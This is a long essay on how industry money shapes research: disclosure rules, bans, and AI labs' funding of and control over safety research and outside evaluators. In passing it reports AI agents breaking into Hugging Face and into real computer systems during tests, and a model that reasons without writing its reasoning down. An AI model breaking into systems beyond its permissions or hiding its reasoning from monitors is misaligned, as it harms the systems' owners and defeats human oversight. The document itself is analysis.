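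None of these documents shows why a company gave a grant to a particular university researcher. The best evidence of this still comes from Google's emails with George Mason University and the leaked plan to use "academic allies" in Europe, neither of which became public through a lawsuit. The UCSF Library, which keeps the tobacco archive, describes its holdings as material from the tobacco, drug, food and chemical industries.

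Lawsuits against AI companies have produced even less. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's experimental agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state had already sent subpoenas, and according to its complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about security incidents. In Florida's complaint against OpenAI, the state's Attorney General draws on the company's public statements and makes the other allegations "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff cannot yet prove first-hand.

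The California case may eventually force OpenAI to release much more. But courts generally limit disclosure to material relevant to the claims, which here concern how OpenAI tested and monitored its models. The files would probably contain a lot about what the company knew of its agents' behaviour but very little about why it funds outside researchers.

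## Disclosure, separation and other safeguards

Journals, universities and governments can protect research from company money without waiting for a court to open the companies' files. The simplest protection is disclosure, which requires authors to tell readers who has paid them. It works best against a company that presents sponsored research as independent, as Google did when its lawyer cited Einer Elhauge's study to the FTC.

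### The open letter to philosophy journals

The open letter that O'Connor and Callender circulated in July 2026 asked all philosophy journals to make authors disclose any conflict of interest that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. According to the extracts in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications*, this would include jobs, consulting, grants and investments, as well as unpaid ties such as past affiliations, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with company employees. The letter also called for disclosures on papers already in print. About 170 people had signed it when O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons on a philosophy blog.

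At least one journal has since changed its rules. A representative of the Journal of Philosophy replied under the post that its editors would consider the letter before reopening submissions the next month. Since reopening on 17 August, the journal has asked authors for a statement about funding and another about potential conflicts of interest. Its *Memo to Authors* (2024) had asked for neither. The timing suggests the letter helped, but the new guidelines give no reason for the change. They also don't define a conflict or make clear whether readers will see the statement, which goes on a title page separate from the anonymous manuscript.

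Some philosophy journals already had such rules. *Philosophy of Science* requires authors to declare any research money they received in the past 36 months if the funder restricted its use, even if it did not pay for the paper, and prints the declaration with the article (Cambridge University Press, *Publishing ethics*). The *Journal of the American Philosophical Association* also requires a declaration but lets the editors decide whether to print it (*Preparing your materials*). O'Connor and Callender's description of philosophy's disclosure norms as "basically non-existent" is therefore too strong, although a declaration that only editors see does not help readers.

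### Travel, personal relationships and old papers

Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry connections, signed the letter but worried about the burden on authors. In the comments under O'Connor and Callender's post, he asked whether a paid trip to an AI conference would count, and said he probably could not find out who had sponsored all his trips over 20 years. O'Connor replied that typical policies cover travel gifts and that professors in California already have to report them. Lin, who also teaches in California, disputed this and pointed out that neither *Science*'s policy nor *Nature*'s mentions travel.

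Callender recalled that drug companies once gave doctors trips to Paris and the Bahamas, which led journals and professional societies to write rules. He did not think there was a fixed line. A lavish conference in Hawaii, open only to people who had never called for AI regulation, would look like a perk, unlike an ordinary academic meeting. A time limit such as the 36 months at *Philosophy of Science* would solve most of Lin's practical problem. Another commenter suggested that authors keep a public register of their interests and refer to it in their papers.

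In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar writes that a rule requiring authors to declare close personal relationships "probably casts too wide a net". Declaring them publicly would expose the private life of someone who did not write the paper, and having a friend at Google is usually a weaker reason to doubt a paper than being paid by the company. Authors could instead declare these relationships only to the editor.

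Kumar also objects that retroactive disclosure applies a rule that did not exist when authors submitted their work, and he suggests that a failure to disclose may call for a correction rather than a retraction. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* is stricter, proposing that journals with established policies audit their past papers and listing mandatory retraction among the possible penalties. An audit is fair if authors broke a rule that existed at the time, but if there was no rule, a short correction would give readers the same information without implying misconduct.

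### How readers treat a disclosed conflict

Disclosure does not stop a company from choosing which researchers to fund. It can help readers only if they know how much less to believe a paper with a conflict of interest. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and the American public about how they react to such conflicts. Of the 3,051 leading economists they contacted, 18% responded, as did 8% of the 12,336 other economists. The polling company YouGov supplied a representative sample of 1,500 adults.

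Each person read short descriptions of nine research findings in random order and rated how much they believed each one. They then read about a possible conflict of interest, with details varied at random, and rated on a seven-point scale how it changed their trust. Barrios and colleagues converted the answers into percentages, counting "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20% and "seriously" less as 50%. Because they chose these values, the differences between conflicts are more reliable than the exact size of each fall.

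| What respondents learned | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company | −37% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The author received a research grant from an interested company | −34% |
| The study used private data from the industry | −20% |
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
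| The company had given up its right to review | +12% |

Respondents' trust fell by only seven more percentage points when the fee was 100 times larger. They cared much more about whether a company could review the paper. Many disclosure statements leave out this information.

Averaged over all the conflicts, trust fell by 28%. Barrios and colleagues argue that this understates how much less readers value a paper with a conflict, because they already suspected some conflicts when they gave their first answers. If r is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict, then:

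discount = r / (1 − λ × (1 − r))

The team set λ at 39%, the share of *American Economic Review* papers from 2019 to 2023 that had a potential conflict. This gives a discount of 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72), or 39%, so readers value a paper with a conflict about 61% as much as an otherwise identical paper without one.

Whether 39% is the right discount depends on the type of study. Barrios and colleagues pooled 53 medical articles that compared industry-funded studies with others. If half of all independent drug studies found a significant result in the drug's favour, then by the team's estimates 56% of company-funded randomised trials and 96% of company-funded observational studies would do so. A reader who took 39% off both would discount the trials too much and the observational studies too little. Nobody has comparable figures to guide readers of AI ethics research.

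The economists were also more forgiving of conflicts that are common in their own field. When the author of a study on stock trading had received a $1 million consulting fee, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among those who study competition between firms. When a paid expert witness for a company wrote about supermarket mergers, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and by 23% among competition economists. Journals usually choose reviewers from the author's own field, so a conflict may reduce reviewers' trust less than it would reduce other readers' trust.

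Respondents may also have overstated their reactions, because they knew the survey was about conflicts of interest. In the two economics journals the team checked, papers with potential conflicts received about as many citations as others. Medical researchers do seem to react to disclosed conflicts. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that after an author disclosed a conflict, other researchers cited that author's earlier work less. Experts who recommend articles to family doctors also chose fewer articles with disclosed conflicts. Barrios and colleagues put the effect on recommendations at 7% to 16.5%, well below the discount they found in their own survey.

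Disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people who knew about an adviser's conflict of interest still discounted the biased advice too little. Some advisers also exaggerated more after disclosing, partly because they felt the warning gave them moral permission. A scientific author has less freedom to exaggerate than a personal adviser because reviewers check the paper.

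Disclosing a tie takes little paperwork, but authors who do it lose some of their readers' trust, which they could have kept by staying silent. Of the social media articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. In the economists' survey, 78% of respondents said their own disclosures had been adequate, but only 2% said the same of economists in general. Audits and penalties would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

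Barrios and colleagues also propose that universities discount papers with conflicts of interest when deciding on promotions, which would give researchers a reason to avoid such conflicts. But their figures measure how much people distrust these papers, not how inaccurate the papers are. A fixed discount of 39% would count as heavily against a sound randomised trial as against a slanted review.

### Refusing the money

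Separation stops the payment itself, so the company can no longer choose whom to support at that university. The precedents come mainly from tobacco. Callender recounts in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?* that Harvard's school of public health banned tobacco money in 2002 and its medical school did so in 2004. Johns Hopkins and Ohio State were among those that followed, and some journals stopped reviewing tobacco-funded papers. But most universities have never had a ban. Stanford decided against one, as did the University of California, whose Senate Council rejected a ban in 2007 by 43 votes to 4 because of concerns about academic freedom.

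Supporters of the ban also appealed to academic freedom. Stanton Glantz argued that refusing tobacco money protected researchers from the industry's influence. Opponents replied that research needs laboratories and staff, so a university that blocks the only available funder in effect blocks the project.

Callender defends some bans with a thought experiment from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A monarch hires an adviser to find out the truth. Pressuring the adviser to report something else would be irrational, because it would defeat the purpose of hiring one. Callender adds outsiders who offer to pay the adviser. If the monarch has strong evidence that the outsiders want to deceive him, he should refuse their money. A university that exists to produce knowledge is in the same position.

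On this argument, a university should judge a funder by its behaviour, not by how harmful its products are. Callender's warning signs include suppressing results, ghostwriting papers, hiding payments and attacking scientists. Even a solar power company could fail this test, and tobacco companies clearly did. The much thinner evidence against Big Tech may justify refusing particular gifts from particular companies, but not banning the whole industry's money.

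In 2019 Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Stanford and other universities stopped taking new funding from the Chinese technology company Huawei, because of national security concerns rather than bias in research. A ban can also be limited to one subject. Fossil Free Research's *Open Letter* asks British and American universities to refuse fossil fuel companies' money for climate research. The equivalent for AI would let a company pay for work on faster chips but not for studies of whether its products discriminate.

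A single university's ban protects its own researchers, but the company can give the same grant to another university that will take it. The company can then keep favoring convenient methods and topics by funding different people. A ban across all universities would prevent this, but would disrupt much more research. Only 9% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 listed company funding, so most research would survive, but projects that need a company's data or unreleased models might not.

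Abdalla and Abdalla proposed housing AI ethics outside computer science, which would be a partial form of separation. Ethicists would then depend less on colleagues and department heads whose own laboratories need company grants. Companies could still pay the ethicists directly, as they now pay some philosophers. The move could also distance ethicists from the people who best understand how the systems work.

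### Conditions on the money

Universities can also take company money on conditions. The American Association of University Professors has long held that researchers may accept any funding as long as academics keep control of academic matters. A contract can guarantee the right to publish, which prevents a sponsor from suppressing a paper or having its lawyers edit the conclusions. Barrios and colleagues want journals to reject any paper that a data provider could review for reasons other than confidentiality, and to make researchers publish their data agreements. A researcher could then tell a company that no good journal would accept its terms, although some companies would then withhold their data.

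The right to publish does not prevent a company from influencing a study before it begins. Barrios and colleagues quote leaked messages from Uber about an academic who had finished a commissioned study and wanted data for an independent, unpaid one. Executives worried about losing "editorial control", but a senior employee saw little risk because Uber could work with the academic "on framing the study" and would "decide what data we share with him".

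Some journals try to prevent selective publication with registered reports, which they agree to publish before anyone knows the results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that a company that already holds the data can analyse it privately and then offer academics only the studies it expects to turn out well, yet the published paper would look unusually trustworthy.

A pooled fund is meant to stop individual companies from choosing which researchers to support. Several companies contribute, and an independent committee awards the grants. But companies in the same industry may all dislike the same research question. The Council for Tobacco Research was a pooled fund, and the industry's lawyers arranged special projects that bypassed its scientific board. To be independent, a fund would need to control every grant and have companies commit payments years ahead, so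 that they could not leave after an unwelcome result. Companies would probably give less on those terms because they would get less in return.

A university's gift committee can read a contract before anyone signs it and strike out a clause that lets the sponsor delay a paper. In the discussion of the open letter, Callender suggested strengthening these committees or adding a panel like the ones that review the ethics of experiments. Such a panel would review only one gift at a time, so it could easily approve 20 grants that were harmless individually but together biased a field. The university also wants the money, which gives its reviewers a conflict of interest.

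None of these conditions gives independent researchers access to data that a company wants to withhold. The European Union's Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for making online platforms share data with researchers, although its effectiveness is still uncertain. Because the Act was written for platforms, it offers little to researchers who need access to an AI lab's unreleased model. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* recommends protecting users' privacy with "clean rooms", where researchers can analyse sensitive data but not take copies away, as with US census data. Independent boards would decide who gets access. The paper also suggests making companies disclose which experiments they have run, even if they keep the results private. Both measures would cost money, and companies might do less internal research if they had to report it.

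### Reasons to accept company money

Even strong critics of the industry see reasons to work with it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* rejects an absolute firewall between academia and industry, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps their ideas reach real products. Company researchers also understand their systems in ways outsiders cannot. Company money can also come quickly. A Google policy manager approved Michael Carrier's grant, whereas a public agency would normally have sent the proposal to outside reviewers.

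The strongest reason to accept company funding is that there may be no other money. The US government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation and disinformation during the four years of the Biden administration, or about $67 million a year. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of that goes to building products, but 0.15% of the total would match the government's yearly average.

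By October 2025 the US government was cutting or ending its funding for research on social media, especially on misinformation. A researcher who turns down a company grant in that area is now less likely to find a public one. That makes it more reasonable for her to accept, but if many researchers accept, the field will depend even more on the companies it studies. Public money would stop companies from choosing the researchers, but the cuts show that politicians can withdraw that money from a whole subject. Callender gives the example of gun violence research, which US law excluded from federal funding for more than two decades. Foundations and a health care company were among the private funders that kept the research going, so the example is a better argument for a variety of funders than for taking money from the industry under study.

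### One grant under each safeguard

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants from video interviews. It gives a university laboratory $600,000 to study whether the software is fair. It chose this laboratory because the professor in charge usually looks for technical corrections and has never questioned whether employers should use such software. The company supplies the interview data but leaves out applicants who quit the interview partway through. The contract also lets the company block publication of any paper.

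The laboratory writes two papers. The first finds that the software makes slightly more errors about women and that a simple correction removes the difference. The second finds that the scores barely predict how well people do their jobs. The company blocks the second paper, then sends the first to a regulator without mentioning that it paid for the research.

| Safeguard | Company chose a convenient laboratory | Data left out some applicants | Company blocked the second paper | Regulator did not know who paid |
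|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in the journal | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Solved if the regulator reads the declaration |
| Guaranteed right to publish | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented | Not prevented |
| University gift review | Seldom prevented | Not prevented | Prevented if the committee removes the clause | Not prevented |
| Pooled fund | Prevented if the committee is independent | Not prevented | Prevented unless a separate data contract allows it | Solved if authors name the fund and its members |
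| Legal access to company data | Not prevented | Other researchers can check | Other researchers can repeat the study | Not prevented |

If the university refused the grant, it would avoid all four problems but might have no study. With a public grant, the professor, or a colleague with a different approach, could choose the question freely but would still need the company's data.

Disclosure, a right to publish and a gift review are cheap enough to use together. With all three, the second paper would be published and the regulator would know who had paid for both, but the company would still have chosen the laboratory, and some applicants would still be missing from the data. If the university relied on disclosure alone, readers might trust the first paper about a third less, although its analysis was sound, and they would have no way of knowing about the second.

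## What the record predicts for safety research funded by AI labs

AI labs, the companies that develop leading AI models, pay for much of the research on whether those models are dangerous. Their researchers test whether a model deceives its users, train it to refuse requests from criminals, and look for ways to detect misbehavior. A lab has a stake in the results because a bad result can delay a product or prompt new regulation.

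A lab's influence over researchers depends on its arrangement with them. It has the most power over its employees, as Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru showed, and less over university researchers who take its grants. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, may take no money from the lab, but they still depend on it for permission to test unreleased models.

### Current grant programmes

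In September 2026 OpenAI invited applications for $5 million in grants to study how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. According to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a single award can reach $1 million. OpenAI's own researchers and experts choose the projects, with help from advisers. One criterion is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are bad for AI companies. The published terms give OpenAI no right to review a paper in advance, but they only encourage grantees to publish and do not guarantee their right to do so. Grantees also do not have to register their plans before they start, although registration would make it harder to drop an awkward result later.

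OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers three weeks earlier. The company promised applicants an answer by 13 November and wants an interim update in the first quarter of 2027. Researchers who work with minors need ethics approval and parental consent, so SmarterArticles argues that the timetable favours surveys and interviews over studies that follow teenagers for years. The worry is fair, but OpenAI asks for early findings only "where appropriate", and a team with a longer study could report its progress instead.

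Two months later, OpenAI accepted stricter terms for a smaller sum. It pledged $2 million, in *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, to a research network within an international coalition on children's rights. The network's charter leaves research teams in control of their conclusions and commits them to publishing negative and inconclusive results. OpenAI could have included the same terms in its earlier grants concerning teenagers.

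Other labs offer services instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. It suggests topics such as making openly released models safer and forecasting risks, and invites other ideas. But researchers can't use Tinker credits to interview people harmed by a chatbot, so the form of the grant favours technical experiments regardless of what the lab thinks of interviews.

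The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose board oversees safety at OpenAI, supports "practical technical solutions" through its AI Resilience programme. Anthropic brings outsiders into the company instead. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists the Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program publish on the company's alignment blog. Both Anthropic programmes are closer to short-term employment than to a university grant.

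### Four predictions

Experience with the tobacco, drug and social media industries suggests a prediction for each way an AI lab can influence research. Each prediction is useful only if some evidence could count against it.

| Source of influence | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | Lab research leans towards topics that help the lab's products | Labs and universities divide their attention in the same way |
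| Control of publication | Unwelcome results appear late, in softer words or not at all | Labs promptly publish results that damage them |
| Employment | Critics leave, or lose their jobs, more often than their colleagues | Critics stay as long as anyone else |
| Control of access | Labs admit evaluators who cooperate | Evaluators keep their access after publishing criticism |

### Do labs study what helps their products?

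*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on research topics. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used language models to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit for it among those institutions.

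Strauss and colleagues emphasise that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas where AI could do serious harm once in use, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%. The counts for each area are more informative. The shares here are calculated from those counts and the totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

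| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
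| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Companies gave twice as much of their attention as universities to accuracy, which covers false statements and coding errors. Customers notice those faults, and a company that fixes them has a better product. Universities gave more than twice as much of their attention as companies to medicine and misinformation. Without accuracy, the listed areas make up about 5% of the universities' papers and 3% of the companies'. These results roughly match the prediction.

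The row on flattery, persuasion and addiction does not fit the pattern, because companies studied these subjects about as often as universities did, even though the findings could embarrass a company that sells a chatbot. But the numbers are tiny, and three more company papers would have raised the companies' share from 0.4% to 0.6%.

The method is also crude, because Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital" and "finance". Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety, so a study of how well a model predicts share prices could count as work on a high-risk area.

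Strauss and colleagues find that research on bias, meaning unjustified differences in how models treat people, now comes almost entirely from universities. In their account, companies increasingly treat bias as a feature of a model's personality that they can adjust before release. University researchers are more likely to ask whether a model scores loan applicants unfairly after a bank starts using it.

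Safety research as a whole accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Within safety, the companies concentrated on alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend, and on testing models before release. Alignment has commercial value because customers want a model that does what they ask. But a researcher who feared that a future model might escape human control would also study alignment, whoever paid her.

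Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. The two often lead to the same research topics, so counting topics cannot fully separate their effects. The attention to accuracy suggests a commercial motive, since a chatbot that invents a legal case causes problems for customers but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

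The counts may also understate the difference in interests, because university researchers might publish much more on everyday harms if they could see the companies' records of how people use AI.

The labs' choice of topics matters beyond their own papers because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues, who conclude that AI companies should disclose more, also have an interest. They work for a project that campaigns for such disclosure with money from foundations including the Omidyar Network.

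Their data end in March 2025. Since then, two leading teams in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, have turned towards work with more immediate uses. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models and now preferred research likely to help safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. He gave safety reasons for the change, such as the need to find out why models had misbehaved, but that work also helps the company sell its models. The change is therefore consistent with the prediction but doesn't give it much support.

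### Do labs delay or soften unwelcome results?

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises an investigation by *WIRED*, whose sources had seen his farewell message. In it, he wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The sources said at least one other team member had left, and that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses. The team had recently reported that AI saved its users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

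OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff he did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, and that because the company puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

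Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should fix the problems its economists find, or that it should think twice before announcing them. Nobody has produced a paper that OpenAI blocked or a figure that it changed. Reuters found much better evidence at Google, where it could compare drafts with published papers. The clearest warning sign at OpenAI is the chain of command. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the executive in charge of the company's public affairs, so an economist who finds that AI destroys jobs would send bad news to the person responsible for the company's political reputation.

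OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* describes the team's approach and begins from a strong belief that AI is transformational. That belief does not rule out bad news, since a technology could transform the economy by putting many people out of work.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for highly capable AI, made a similar complaint before Cunningham did, when he resigned in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output that it was hard for him to publish on all the topics he cared about. He also gave other reasons for leaving, such as wanting to work on problems across the whole industry, and called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

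OpenAI offered him money, computing credits and early access to its models for his new research. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that he had not decided whether to accept, because accepting might compromise his independence or appear to. OpenAI could have kept supporting a critic this way, but he would have faced the constraints of a grantee instead of those of an employee.

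Companies can also change the emphasis of a result after the research is finished. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether Anthropic's model Claude could do alignment research by itself. They gave it ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, that already had public tests. Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on another model and kept improving it. Its best methods reduced all ten problems and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

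Chen and colleagues explain that they chose problems whose solutions are easy to measure. In harder parts of alignment research, people cannot easily tell whether an automated researcher has made a mistake. Anthropic gave its web page about the study a bolder title, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which leaves out "well-characterized" and adds "reliably". The page does explain that Claude worked on public benchmarks, so anyone who reads past the headline can see the study's limits. This makes it a much milder case than Google's deletion of a finding about copyrighted text.

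### Do critics leave?

Many safety researchers have left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of highly capable AI and that only about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up". Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's long-term safety research, said on leaving that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler later left too, and called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble".

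Departures can change what a lab publishes even if its managers never edit a paper. Suppose 15 of a lab's original 30 researchers were critics of the company, and ten critics and four others left. Critics would then make up five of the remaining 16, or 31% instead of half. The effect resembles how funders can shift what a field publishes by choosing which researchers get grants.

Researchers also change jobs for ordinary reasons, however, so confirming the prediction would require comparing critics with similar colleagues who had no complaints. People who leave in protest are easier to count because they are more likely to explain themselves in public. Leaving also doesn't always remove a critic from lab-funded research. Leike went to Anthropic, while Cunningham joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

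#### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute concerning METR. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2 October 2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three researchers had done.

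Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

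Both accounts could be partly true. A lab has good reasons to protect some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make the technology safer. To judge them, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google is hard to judge because outsiders lack the same kind of information.

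The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is right. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI had discouraged open disagreement about safety by the way it talked about their dismissals. An employee who is unsure what she may tell an evaluator now has a strong reason to say less.

### Who gets access?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

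Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December. Its staff will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms.

| | What OpenAI controls | What Transluce controls |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays for computing, equipment and workspace | Accepts no payment |
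| Staff | Approves each person | Supplies the team |
| Access | Decides whether to grant each further request | Will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused |
| Report | Sees it early and can ask for removal of non-public information | Controls the text and can say whether removals affected its conclusions |
| Unreleased models | Can stop Transluce publishing any results about them | Will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

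The restriction on unreleased models is the most serious. If Transluce found that a new model deceived its developers, it could tell the committee but could not warn the public until OpenAI released the model. In return, Transluce can see test records and the model's written reasoning, which outsiders normally cannot. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Other evaluators are also restricted. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees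 can point out what an evaluator has missed. The academics in Meta's 2020 election study had a similar problem because they often had to know what to ask for.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He still thinks the company has fallen short of Altman's promise.

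The terms show that OpenAI could favour cooperative evaluators, but not that it has. METR's case is the best test so far. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August, and OpenAI still chose it as one of the four assessors. In early November METR also published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development, and the assessment worried many people in the field. These cases count against the strongest form of the prediction, that an evaluator loses access after one awkward report.

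A weaker version could still be true. Dropping METR after such a public incident would have looked terrible, and a lab may treat a less famous evaluator differently. Evaluators may also hold back to protect their next invitation, especially if they hope to work at a lab later. OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could reduce that temptation. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rules also give the company time to fix problems before publication. A short delay can protect the public if a report describes a security flaw that criminals could use. But if a lab can extend the delay until it has released the model, buyers will learn of the problem too late. Transluce's list of refused requests should provide firmer evidence, particularly if other evaluators publish similar lists.

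### Labs that publish bad news about themselves

A company that cared only about its image would not have published much of what the labs released in 2026. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes six cases from the previous six months in which the company's models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, and explains how it will report others. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to poor operational security and to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also announced plans for an independent review by METR.

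Outsiders already knew about some of the year's incidents or would probably have found out. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have hidden the attack on Hugging Face from that company. A company may gain by being the first to disclose such incidents. Anthropic's October report, listed on its *Alignment* page, is better evidence of openness because it also covers unintended actions during the company's internal use of Claude. Few outsiders could have discovered those actions.

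The company's researchers have criticised its methods too. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that one of Anthropic's newest models was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. Anthropic relies on alignment training to make Claude safe, so a sponsor that vetted research for good news would have had reason to remove both statements.

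Many safety researchers joined the labs because they fear what AI could do, which may explain some of the candour. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted for the public from an internal document, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers current models fairly well aligned but remains "very worried" about future ones. He thanks 19 people for their comments, including Leike, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety. Managers who wanted to hide bad results would have to overrule people who took the job to find them, and those people could resign and talk to reporters.

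Bad news about AI can also help a lab. It can make the technology seem powerful, as Kumar suggests, and any strict rules that follow may burden smaller competitors more. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture regulators, according to eWeek. When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype.

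This suggests that comparing the kinds of risk labs warn about is a better test than counting unflattering papers. If labs publish alarming results partly because they benefit, they should be more willing to warn about the power of future models than about ordinary harm from current products, such as bad medical advice. The scarcity of company papers on medicine fits that pattern. Anthropic's reports on break-ins fit it less well, because businesses that let Claude use their computers have an immediate reason to worry about break-ins.

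### How to read a funded finding

A reader who learns that a lab paid for a safety study still has to decide how much to believe it. Suppose half of new AI systems are safe and half are dangerous, and each study classifies a system as one or the other. The error rates in this example are hypothetical because nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Independent study | Lab-funded study |
|---|---|---|
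| Says "safe" about a safe system | 90% | 95% |
| Says "safe" about a dangerous system | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that the system is safe if the study says "safe" | 82% | 66% |
| Chance that the system is dangerous if the study says "dangerous" | 89% | 91% |

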